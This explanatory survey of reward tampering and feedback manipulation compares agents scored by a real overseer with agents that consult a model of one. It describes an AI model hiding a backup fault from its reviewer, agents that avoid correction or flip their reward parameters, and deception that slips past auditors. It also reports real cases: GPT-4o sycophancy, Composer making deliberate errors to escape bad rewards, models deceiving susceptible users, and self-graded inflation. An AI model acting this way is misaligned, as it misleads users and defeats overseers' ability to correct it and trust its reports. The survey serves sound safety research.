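# Overseers inside the world versus oversight built into the objective

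## An agent, its overseer and the two designs

Designers of artificial agents often rely on human judgement to decide what counts as good work. An agent's overseer is the person or group whose judgement should guide it. Designers can score the agent on the verdict a real overseer gives, or they can have the agent consult its own model of what the overseer would say while it chooses what to do. An agent scored on the real verdict gains from anything that makes the verdict more favourable, which may include influencing the overseer. An agent that consults a model gains nothing from a later verdict, so it has less reason to influence the overseer, but its conduct depends on a model that may be wrong. Most of the work on this choice comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical scores, and from the safety research that grew up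 around it.

### One assistant and one reviewer

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to answer letters and maintain its software, and a reviewer called Hugh rates each piece of work from 0 to 10. The assistant is an agent, which here means only a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its actions include sending a letter, changing a file and asking Hugh a question. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed. Training usually produces the policy, so nobody needs to have written it down. A reward is a number that measures how well things are going, and a standard reinforcement learner acts to maximize the expected sum of its rewards.

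An evaluator is whatever turns a situation, a plan or an action into such a number. Hugh is the evaluator if his ratings go straight to the agent as rewards. A program that counts passed software tests is also an evaluator, as is a neural network trained on a few thousand of Hugh's old ratings. Hugh remains the overseer in each case, since the program and the network only stand in for him.

The agent may not receive the number it should. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind. If Hugh misreads a report and gives 9 to a repair that does not work, the observed reward is 9 and the intended reward is much lower.

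Many systems receive no reward once they are in use, because their designers freeze the policy when training ends. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, argue that such a system still acts as if it were pursuing its training reward, and that describing it this way is useful because it predicts what the system does. Saying that an agent "gains" something or "has reason" to do something means only that this kind of description predicts its behavior.

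### Where Hugh's rating enters

Let *H*(*a*) stand for Hugh's state of mind when he rates an action *a*, including his knowledge, mood and standards. The action may have affected all of these, so *H* depends on *a*. Let *R*(*a*, *H*(*a*)) be the rating he then enters. With an **overseer in the world**, the agent's score is the rating he actually enters, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected value of *R*(*a*, *H*(*a*)). The action appears twice in the formula, once as what Hugh rates and once as a cause of how he rates it.

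With a **modelled overseer**, the agent chooses an action by using what it has learned so far to estimate how Hugh would rate each action *a*. It picks the action with the highest estimate, *M*(*a*). Whatever the action later does to Hugh doesn't change *M*(*a*).

Suppose the assistant has broken the company's backups. It can report the fault or write a summary that hides it. If Hugh knew what each option involved, he would give the report 6 and the concealment 2. After reading the misleading summary, though, he would give the concealment 9. An agent with an overseer in the world compares 6 with 9 and conceals the fault, while an agent with an accurate modelled overseer compares 6 with 2 and reports it.

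The result depends on what *M* estimates. If *M* forecasts the number that Hugh will type after reading the summary, it gives concealment a 9, and the designers have the same problem as before, except that they use a forecast instead of waiting for Hugh's rating. An agent with an overseer in the world may well contain a model of Hugh too, since it has to forecast his ratings to plan. The designs differ in whether the agent counts the action's effect on Hugh as part of the score. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make the same point about a system that recommends posts. If its reward is the number of real clicks, it may gain by changing the user's opinions. They consider rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, provided the model predicts what the user would click if earlier posts had not influenced him. They suggest training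 the model on how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered it individually.

The idea is easier to understand if a machine replaces Hugh. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the problems facing agents that are part of their environment, describes a box that issues rewards. An agent built to get high output from the box has a motive to seize it. If the agent instead uses the box to score the expected outcome of each plan, a plan to seize the box will presumably score badly.

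Demski's essay *Stable Pointers to Value II* distinguishes two kinds of agent with modelled overseers. One kind uses its current evaluator to judge whole future plans. The other, the approval-directed agent, is a worked-out proposal in which the agent picks the single action it expects its overseer to rate highest. A rating of one action is of little use if it ignores what the action leads to, so approval, as *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the term, takes the action's long-term consequences into account.

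### Incentive, ability and behaviour

The agent can influence Hugh without manipulating him. For example, a clear account of why a repair took three days may legitimately raise his rating. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use "manipulation" only for influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers evidence and reasons the person can examine.

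An agent has an incentive to manipulate Hugh if doing so would raise its score, but it may not act on that incentive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists several possible reasons: too little data, too little training, low capacity, or a training process that has settled on a policy that is only locally optimal. A system can also behave manipulatively without an incentive. For example, a language model may reproduce manipulative phrases from the internet text it learned from, even when this would not improve a reviewer's rating.

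Uesato and colleagues write that whether a system tampers with its feedback depends on its capability as well as its incentives. An incentive that does no harm in a weak system may therefore lead to tampering in a stronger one, which is the main reason for studying incentives separately. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the agents of the day mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. That could change with the next system, and their results about incentives were meant to hold even if it did.

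Incentive and ability are not completely separate, however. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system's incentive to influence people depends on its power to do so. If nothing the assistant can write would sway Hugh, it has nothing to gain by trying. It helps to treat whether some available action would sway Hugh as part of incentive, and to reserve "ability" for whether the agent can find that action and carry it out.

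Akbulut and colleagues offer some evidence that a model can manipulate more often without manipulating more successfully. In nine experiments, 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model. The experimenters gave the model a hidden goal, and in one condition also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. They counted how often it used such techniques and measured how far participants' beliefs and actions shifted compared with those of people who read static information cards. The frequency of manipulation did not consistently predict its success. The measure of success includes ordinary persuasion, however, and because the experimenters supplied the goal, the results concern the model's behaviour and ability and do not show whether training had rewarded manipulation.

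### Tampering, and rewards that are simply bad

Reward tampering is improper influence on the process that produces the reward. Some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. When the reward depends on human judgements, an agent can also influence those judgements, which is called feedback tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, so the assistant's ratings go up.

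Input tampering corrupts the information that reaches the evaluator but leaves the evaluator itself unchanged. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. A doctored log would mislead Hugh about the facts in the same way, without changing his standards.

An agent can also do well out of a badly written reward without interfering with the reward process. Suppose a program pays the assistant one point for every customer complaint it closes, and the assistant closes them unread. The complaints are closed and the program counts them correctly, but the designers chose the wrong thing to count. Neither design fixes this by itself, since a model of Hugh can be just as wrong about what matters as a program can. Researchers use the terms for these problems loosely. *An Aristotelian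 ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) follows the common practice of using "reward hacking" as the wider term, with tampering as its most studied form, and notes that some frameworks also include the exploitation of bad rewards.

Everitt and colleagues define improper influence by reference to the designers' assumptions, for instance that the agent leaves the reward program's code alone. An agent tampers with the reward function when it influences that function by making such an assumption fail. It tampers with the inputs when it changes the relation between the facts and the evaluator's information beyond the range the designers intended. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera reports, but stays within that range. The agent's movements alone therefore do not show whether it has tampered; one also has to know which part of the world the designers regard as the reward process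 and what they assumed about it.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

Much of the formal work on these incentives uses causal influence diagrams, which consist of nodes and arrows, with no chain of arrows leading back to its starting point. Square decision nodes represent the agent's choices. Diamond-shaped utility nodes represent the quantities whose expected sum the agent tries to maximize. Round chance nodes represent everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence, while a dotted arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it decides.

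The diagrams are used to find instrumental goals, which are things the agent can bring about to raise its score. Influencing *X* can be an instrumental goal only if *X* lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility node. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues prove a precise version of this for diagrams with one decision. They compare the utility *U* that results from the agent's choice with *U*<sub>*X*<sub>*d*</sub></sub>, the utility that would result if *X* alone responded to a different decision *d*. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, under every optimal policy, the expected values of these two utilities differ, given what the agent has observed.

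One half of the proof covers the case where no path runs from the decision through *X* to the utility. Then either the decision cannot affect *X* or *X* cannot affect the utility, and in both cases the two quantities are equal. The other half covers the case where such a path exists, by constructing at least one model with the same arrows in which the incentive is present.

A diagram can rule out an incentive, but it cannot prove that one is present, because "at least one model" does not mean every model. An arrow means that one thing can depend on another, but in a given model it may not. If Hugh rates everything 10, the diagram still has a path from the assistant's action through his state of mind to his rating, but the assistant gains nothing by using it.

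In a diagram with several decisions, if every path from *X* to the utility passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence *X* is to make it more informative. Hugh's answers to the assistant's questions may be an example, when they affect the score only through what the assistant does after hearing them.

The method has limits that matter when comparing designs. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure the relative strength of incentives, and that whoever draws the diagram must already know the causal relations. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis descriptive and contrasts it with measuring whether adding an incentive to a running system changes what the system does.

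In the diagram for an overseer in the world, the assistant's action is the square and Hugh's delivered rating is the diamond. Two paths join them:

- action → finished work → delivered rating
- action → Hugh's state of mind → delivered rating

The designers want the assistant to earn its score by the upper path. But there is also a lower path, so the diagram doesn't rule out an incentive to influence Hugh.

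For a modelled overseer the diamond is the estimated rating, and the arrows run differently:

- action → estimated rating
- Hugh's past ratings → model of Hugh → estimated rating
- action → Hugh's later state of mind → delivered rating

The delivered rating is now a round node, and no arrow leads to the diamond from it or from Hugh's later state of mind, so influencing Hugh cannot be an instrumental goal in this diagram. But the diagram covers only a single choice, with the model already fixed. If the agent keeps learning from Hugh's ratings, a diagram of several choices needs more arrows.

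The troublesome arrow, from the action to Hugh's state of mind, exists only because the agent and Hugh inhabit the same world. *Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside, seeing it only on a screen and affecting it only through a controller, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning treats every agent like Alexei. As Kumar and colleagues point out, it assumes that no action can disturb the channel through which the agent receives its reward. This assumption is harmless for a chess program scored by the rules of chess, but it fails for the assistant, because Hugh has to read its letters and reports before he can rate them.

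## Overseers in the world: why a score invites influence over the scorer

An agent with an overseer in the world can raise its score by improving its work or by changing how the overseer scores it. Everitt and colleagues formalized this in their 2021 analysis of reward tampering, modeling the reward function as part of the world that the agent's actions can alter.

### A reward function within the agent's reach

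At each time step *t* the world is in a state *S*<sub>*t*</sub> and the agent takes an action *A*<sub>*t*</sub>. The reward function has adjustable parameters, written Θ (theta), which determine how much reward each state earns. Θ<sub>*t*</sub> stands for the parameters in force at step *t*, and Θ<sub>\*</sub> for the parameters that would express the intended task. The observed and intended rewards for the same state are then:

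- observed reward: *R*(*S*<sub>*t*</sub>; Θ<sub>*t*</sub>)
- intended reward: *R*(*S*<sub>*t*</sub>; Θ<sub>\*</sub>)

If Hugh is the evaluator, *S*<sub>*t*</sub> is the condition of the company's letters and software, and Θ<sub>*t*</sub> covers his standards and mood that day.

The parameters can change between steps. The probability of each new value depends on the old value, on Θ<sub>\*</sub>, on the state and on the agent's action. Θ<sub>\*</sub> matters because the user may correct the reward function, and the action matters because the agent may help or hinder the correction, or change the parameters itself. The agent's first action can therefore affect the next reward along two paths, like those in the diagram of Hugh's ratings:

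- *A*<sub>1</sub> → *S*<sub>2</sub> → *R*<sub>2</sub>
- *A*<sub>1</sub> → Θ<sub>2</sub> → *R*<sub>2</sub>

The designers intend the agent to take the first path, but a standard reinforcement learner counts rewards from either. Everitt and colleagues conclude in their Claim 1 that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function.

They write "may" because a path in a diagram does not prove the incentive is present. The model also concerns agents that learn while acting in the same environment that produces their rewards. Everitt and colleagues expect many of the results to carry over to agents that learn from stored data, but left the details to later work.

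### Rocks and diamonds

Their running example is a gridworld, a simulated world of square cells like a chessboard. The agent moves one cell at a time and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want it to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. At every step it receives

Θ<sub>diamond</sub> × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ<sub>rock</sub> × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1. They start with the wrong signs, so the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. A user occupies one cell, and if the agent steps there, the user sets Θ<sub>diamond</sub> to +1 and Θ<sub>rock</sub> to −1, as intended. Each parameter also has its own cell, and the agent can flip the parameter's sign by stepping on it. The designers assume that the agent will not walk around the user or step on the parameter cells, but nothing in the world prevents it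 from doing either.

Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks to collect, with room for all three in the goal area. Once the objects are in place, the agent earns the following at every step:

| What the agent does | Θ<sub>rock</sub> | Θ<sub>diamond</sub> | Objects in the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user and gathers diamonds | −1 | +1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
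| Avoids the user and gathers rocks | +1 | −1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both parameters to +1 and gathers everything | +1 | +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

Visiting the user lowers the agent's maximum reward from 2 to 1, so the agent has a reason to avoid correction even if it never touches the parameters. It can get even more reward by flipping Θ<sub>diamond</sub> while Θ<sub>rock</sub> is still +1. The detour takes a few steps, but the agent then gets the extra reward at every later step, so tampering increases its total reward in any episode that is long enough. Everitt and colleagues report that an optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. By the designers' measure, this is worse than leaving the goal area empty.

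### Delusion boxes

An agent can also deceive the evaluator about the facts without changing the parameters. Everitt and colleagues model this with a reward function that sees only an observation, *O*<sub>*t*</sub> = *O*(*S*<sub>*t*</sub>; Θ<sup>O</sup><sub>*t*</sub>), where Θ<sup>O</sup> describes how the observation relates to the facts that matter for the task. They conclude from the path *A*<sub>1</sub> → Θ<sup>O</sup><sub>2</sub> → *O*<sub>2</sub> → *R*<sub>2</sub> that a standard reinforcement learner may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function (Claim 6). In a second version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four cells at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view. It earns the most reward by covering all four cells with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

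Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the extreme case in 2011: a "delusion box" that an agent builds around itself and its reward function to gain complete control over what the reward function observes. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues credit Ring and Orseau with showing that any reinforcement learner is vulnerable to this problem, and present a small version of it. An agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. The agent can also put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered. Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on this and several other worlds. Both learned to earn the observed reward quite well, but they did badly by the designers' measure in the worlds where the two differed.

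An agent that shares its observations with the evaluator harms itself by corrupting them, because it needs the same information to act. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears if the agent and the evaluator have separate observations. This is the case for Hugh's assistant, which can read the server logs while Hugh reads its summaries, so it can write a misleading summary without losing any information itself.

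### When any reward might be wrong

Leike and colleagues ask how the agent could know that the bucket is a cheat and not an ingenious solution, like a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. The agent can't tell from the reward, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that no agent can find out without further assumptions.

They add a corruption function to the usual model. In each state it takes the intended reward and returns the reward the agent observes, which may be different. Corruption here includes tampering, broken sensors and badly chosen rewards. In one example, water from the shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, and the robot finds that it gets the maximum reward whenever it stands there. They measure performance by regret, the intended reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for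 the world it is actually in.

If the intended reward could be any function of the state, and the corruption could be any function too, then for every policy there is a possible world in which its regret is at least half of the worst regret any policy could have. To see why, take any world A with rewards between 0 and 1. Construct a world B with the same layout and the same observed rewards, but with the intended reward of each state equal to 1 minus its value in A. B is possible because every corruption function is possible. The agent receives the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and any increase in its total intended reward in A means an equal decrease in B. Its regrets in A and B therefore add up to the difference between the best and worst totals available in A, so its regret in at least one of the two worlds is at least half of that difference.

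The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not surprising, since unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between the observed and the intended reward. But it shows that any proposed solution must assume something about where the reward can be trusted.

Their next result is more troubling because it holds even under generous assumptions. They suppose that only a limited number of states are corrupt, that the agent can never get trapped, and that states with high intended reward are plentiful. They then compare an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that maximizes intended reward and treats observed reward only as evidence. In some classes of worlds, both have an average regret of 1 − 1/|*S*|, where |*S*| is the number of states and 1 is the maximum regret. The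 second agent fails because it cannot tell which states are corrupt. It works out which observed reward best indicates high intended reward and goes to a state with that observed reward, so it may end up in the shower even though it is pursuing intended reward.

Everitt and colleagues say the difficulty arises because, in standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If a corrupt state gives a high reward, nothing the agent observes in other states can contradict it.

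### From corrupt rewards to intervention

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, ask what a very capable agent would conclude from rewards like these. If Hugh gives a repair 8 out of 10, the agent could suppose that it received 8 because the repair works, which is what Hugh meant to convey, or because the number 8 entered the ratings database. The first hypothesis is about something distant in the world, and the second is about the nearby machinery that delivers the reward. In ordinary work, both fit the data equally well.

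The agent can test whether its reward depends on successful repairs or on the number in the database by arranging for an 8 to be entered after a repair that does not work. If it receives 8, that is evidence against the repair hypothesis and consistent with the database hypothesis. If it receives a low number, it learns only that the reward travels by some other route. No observation can refute the general idea that the reward is whatever arrives through the channel, because the agent only ever observes the reward that arrives. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an advanced agent would have an incentive to intervene in the channel. Their argument needs six assumptions, and people have disputed most of them.

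The argument assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including whatever produces the reward, at least as well as people do. Critics reply that an agent can understand where reward comes from without pursuing reward. For example, a monk may know that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation, but refuse it because he knows it would also change what he cares about.

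The argument also assumes that the agent weighs the benefits and drawbacks of learning more and acts accordingly, but designers can build agents that do not. A pessimistic agent plans for the worst case it considers plausible, so it may never try a risky experiment. A quantilizer chooses at random among the better actions that some trusted policy might take, instead of searching for the best one. Cohen accepts that the argument might not apply to such agents, but suspects that quantilization in particular may limit how capable an agent can become.

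The agent must also not start out strongly biased against the hypothesis about the channel. Cohen concedes that this condition can fail. For a program that has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning at chess" is far simpler than a theory about a computer, a memory cell and a simulated game. But an agent that does useful work in the wider world needs a model of that world anyway, and that model will include its own reward machinery.

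The agent must lose little by running the experiment, whichever hypothesis is true. This is less likely for an agent that cares only about the next few minutes, since the experiment takes up a large part of that time. An agent that has stopped learning has no use for the experiment.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that, if nobody can give a theoretical reason why intervention is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably intervene. One way to challenge this assumption is to supply such a reason. Cohen has proposed sealing the agent and its human operator in a box throughout each episode, so that nothing the agent causes outside the box can affect its reward before the episode ends. He doubts that many developers would accept the inconvenience unless they were already worried about this argument.

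The final assumption is that an advanced agent can beat less capable opponents when winning is possible. Here, the opponents are people trying to take back control. An agent that controls its own reward and maximizes it over a long future can still make losing that control a little less likely, and each further precaution takes resources. This is the reply to readers who have objected that such an agent might simply be satisfied. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the end of this process as competition for resources such as energy, with none left for people to grow food.

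This last step is the most alarming and depends most on the agent's power. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by modifying the objective, but argue that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to produce a catastrophe. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that long-term planning agents in general, not only reinforcement learners, have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control. They think tests are unlikely to reveal this danger in sufficiently capable agents, and propose that developers should not be permitted to build such agents.

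### Does training on reward produce an agent that seeks it?

Everything so far assumes that the agent maximizes reward. Researchers have sometimes taken this to be true by definition, as Daniel Dewey did when he wrote that reinforcement learners act to maximize their expected observed rewards. The alignment researcher Alex Turner rejects that definition in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. An agent trained to fetch pizza would be a reward optimizer if it preferred the reward signal to the pizza. Turner argues that training on reward will not normally produce such an agent.

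The argument depends on how training changes a policy. Turner later limited it to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world, such as the algorithms PPO and REINFORCE. In their basic form these methods adjust the policy in the direction

∇*J* = E[ Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ∇log π(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) · *R*(τ) ].

Here π(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the probability that the policy takes action *a*<sub>*t*</sub> in situation *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, and *R*(τ) is the total reward of a run τ. Actions from well-rewarded runs become more probable. Reward determines the size of each adjustment, but the policy need not represent reward, let alone value it.

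So training can reinforce only what the agent has done. If the assistant never writes a misleading summary during training, Hugh's ratings can't make such summaries more likely, even if he would have rated one highly. Everitt and colleagues mention a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains. The rats soon pressed it so compulsively that they forgot to eat and sleep, but a rat that had never touched the button would not have formed the habit.

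Turner's objection doesn't refute Claim 1, because the claim is about what the objective rewards. But it is a reason not to predict tampering from the objective alone. In some settings, training provably converges on the best policy for the reward, and that policy tampers if tampering yields more reward. Whether a realistic training run reaches that policy depends on what the agent tries during training.

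Agents that plan are different, because they can work out that pressing a button would bring reward without ever having pressed it. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, records the essayist Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Critics of Turner cite AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches possible continuations, as a case the policy-gradient argument does not cover.

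Cohen supports this point with a thought experiment in which an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each new game and then do that. Turner's defenders answer that people play new games successfully by guessing what counts as success, and that they may chase a high score only because they enjoy competing. Cohen replies that an agent satisfies his assumption if it investigates the source of its reward and acts on what it finds, whatever its motive. This seems right for agents that must learn new tasks from reward alone, but it does not show that an agent would use the same strategy on tasks it already knows how to do.

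Demski agrees with Turner that a reinforcement learner need not seek control of its reward. He argues that the problem lies in what training can correct. Suppose one candidate policy pursues good repairs and another pursues whatever the reward process will score highly. When the two policies act differently, the second earns at least as much reward if it is equally competent. Hugh's ratings can weed out policies that misjudge what he will reward, but they can't penalize a policy for tracking his ratings too closely.

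Turner has answered that the timing of rewards may matter more than their content. An agent might come to value diamonds before it knows anything about its training. By the time it learns how training works, its concern for diamonds may already earn nearly all the available reward, which leaves little pressure to develop a concern for reward itself. Demski tentatively doubts this. As he understands large neural networks, they contain something close to every hypothesis from the start, and a given piece of data pushes them in much the same direction whenever it arrives. He thinks this may be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning. Turner objects that the argument would prove too much, because an agent that cared about diamonds, learned about its training and then set its own learning rate to zero would keep its values whatever rewards came later.

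Demski accepts that fixing good values early might work in principle, but has trouble imagining powerful methods for doing it. The prospects look worse for systems built on language models. Turner once argued that reward-seeking could hardly take hold early in training, before an agent has learned anything about reward, but he withdrew that argument because language models are trained on text about reward, and about machines that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer, and classifies the unintended shortcuts that language models take as exploiting a badly specified task.

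### Penalties for the tampering one knows about

Designers could try to close the gap by punishing tampering. In the case of the broken backups, Hugh would give an honest report 6 and a misleading summary 9. If the company adds an auditor who takes off 5 points for any deception he recognizes, the misleading summary earns 4, less than the honest report. But suppose the assistant can also write a summary that contains only true statements and never mentions the fault. Hugh gives it 8, and the auditor doesn't notice the deception. The assistant still scores highest by deceiving Hugh, and training now favours the deception that the auditor misses.

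Demski makes the same point about training examples. Designers might punish an AI system for interfering with its reward circuitry and reward it for leaving the circuitry alone. The system could learn this perfectly and still manipulate the people who give the rewards, because none of the examples covered manipulating people. More examples help only with the kinds of tampering that somebody has thought of. The penalty is also part of the observed reward, so it applies only when the evaluator notices the tampering, and the most successful tampering goes unnoticed. A detector trained to recognize tampering has blind spots too, and an agent can learn to evade it. Everitt and colleagues expect a similar limit to isolating or encrypting the reward process, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences.

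## What trained systems have done with influence over their feedback

Alex Turner's objection raises the empirical question of how often systems try influencing their evaluator, since training can reinforce that influence only if the system first tries it. The evidence comes from systems that learned from feedback on their own behavior. Some pleased or misled people, some changed their own scores, and others exploited tests their designers had written badly.

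### Ratings from real users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The new signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

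Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI trusted the users. If flattery raises ratings, a trial based on ratings will favour the flattering model, however many people take part. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

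The episode involved real people and a widely used product, but it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. In its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the behavior on too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither explanation requires GPT-4o to have planned to win good ratings. Training may have reinforced agreeable answers because users rewarded them.

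Cursor, which makes programming software, also trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company converts these reactions into rewards and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours. In a trial, the method reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor at first discarded interactions that contained a certain kind of error, and Composer learned to make that error on tasks it would probably fail, so it received no bad rewards for those failures. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written.

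Neither Composer's deliberate errors nor its needless questions made anyone think better of its work. The errors kept bad results out of the reward data, which is close to tampering, while the questions exploited a badly designed reward. Cursor fixed both problems but published no figures for how often either occurred. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get something done are less forgiving. This is plausible for code, which people can run, but the users who tried and liked the new GPT-4o had less to check its answers against.

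### An earlier experiment with simulated users

About half a year before the GPT-4o update, researchers had produced similar behaviour on purpose. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. Williams and colleagues trained the model on the best and worst rated conversations, collected new ones, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. They used four settings:

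| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful desire, such as drug use | Encourage the user to act on it |
| Travel booking with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the fault | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| Advice about a harmful action | The user going ahead and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
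| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree even with extreme views |

Before training, the model flattered users' political views and sometimes gave bad advice, but otherwise behaved well. The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

These results assume that every user rewards bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues relaxed the assumption in the therapy setting by making only 2% of users susceptible. The susceptible users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It treated two users differently even when they differed only in these traits. It still singled out susceptible users when their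 descriptions did not call them gullible.

Such a model is hard to catch with tests that average over many users. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, it scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about the fault and began talking users out of their trips instead. Hugh's auditor had the same problem.

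The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers chose settings in which harmful answers earned the best ratings, and tested no real people. They reply that the result matters even if only a small minority of real users would give such ratings, because the model can single out those users. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on ratings led models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions. Annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person rating its answer.

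*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how training on human ratings can go wrong even when the raters aren't gullible. If a model's answers that promote a certain brand also tend to be better written, raters will prefer them for the writing, and training will reinforce the promotion as well. The model doesn't need to know it is being trained for this to happen.

### Models that change their own scores

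In all these cases the score depended at least partly on a user's reaction. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, grade themselves. The models learned to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence, under three conditions:

- **Control:** the model gives no grade, and an external score is its reward.
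- **Honest:** the model grades its own answer, but the external score is still its reward.
- **Self-graded:** the model's own grade is its reward.

The honest and self-graded conditions use the same request for a grade, so any difference between them comes from the model's control over its reward. On summaries, Llama's self-graded reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as average grade minus average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the self-graded condition and 0.55 in the honest one. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the model controlled its reward and near zero or negative when it did not.

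Control over the reward therefore added about 0.37 to the inflation on summaries. Some of the other 0.55 may come from the scoring method, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low mark. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still reached an accuracy of 0.75, so inflating grades did not always stop a model from learning its task.

Africa and Ting also prove that grade inflation is the best strategy under simple assumptions. Suppose a manipulative action is always available and earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most *r*, which is less than 1. The model can earn the maximum at every later step by repeating the manipulative action, so honest work earns at least 1 − *r* less now and can't bring any extra reward later. The experiment comes close to meeting these assumptions, since the model only has to write a higher number,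 so it is poor evidence about whether a model would discover a more difficult way to change its score.

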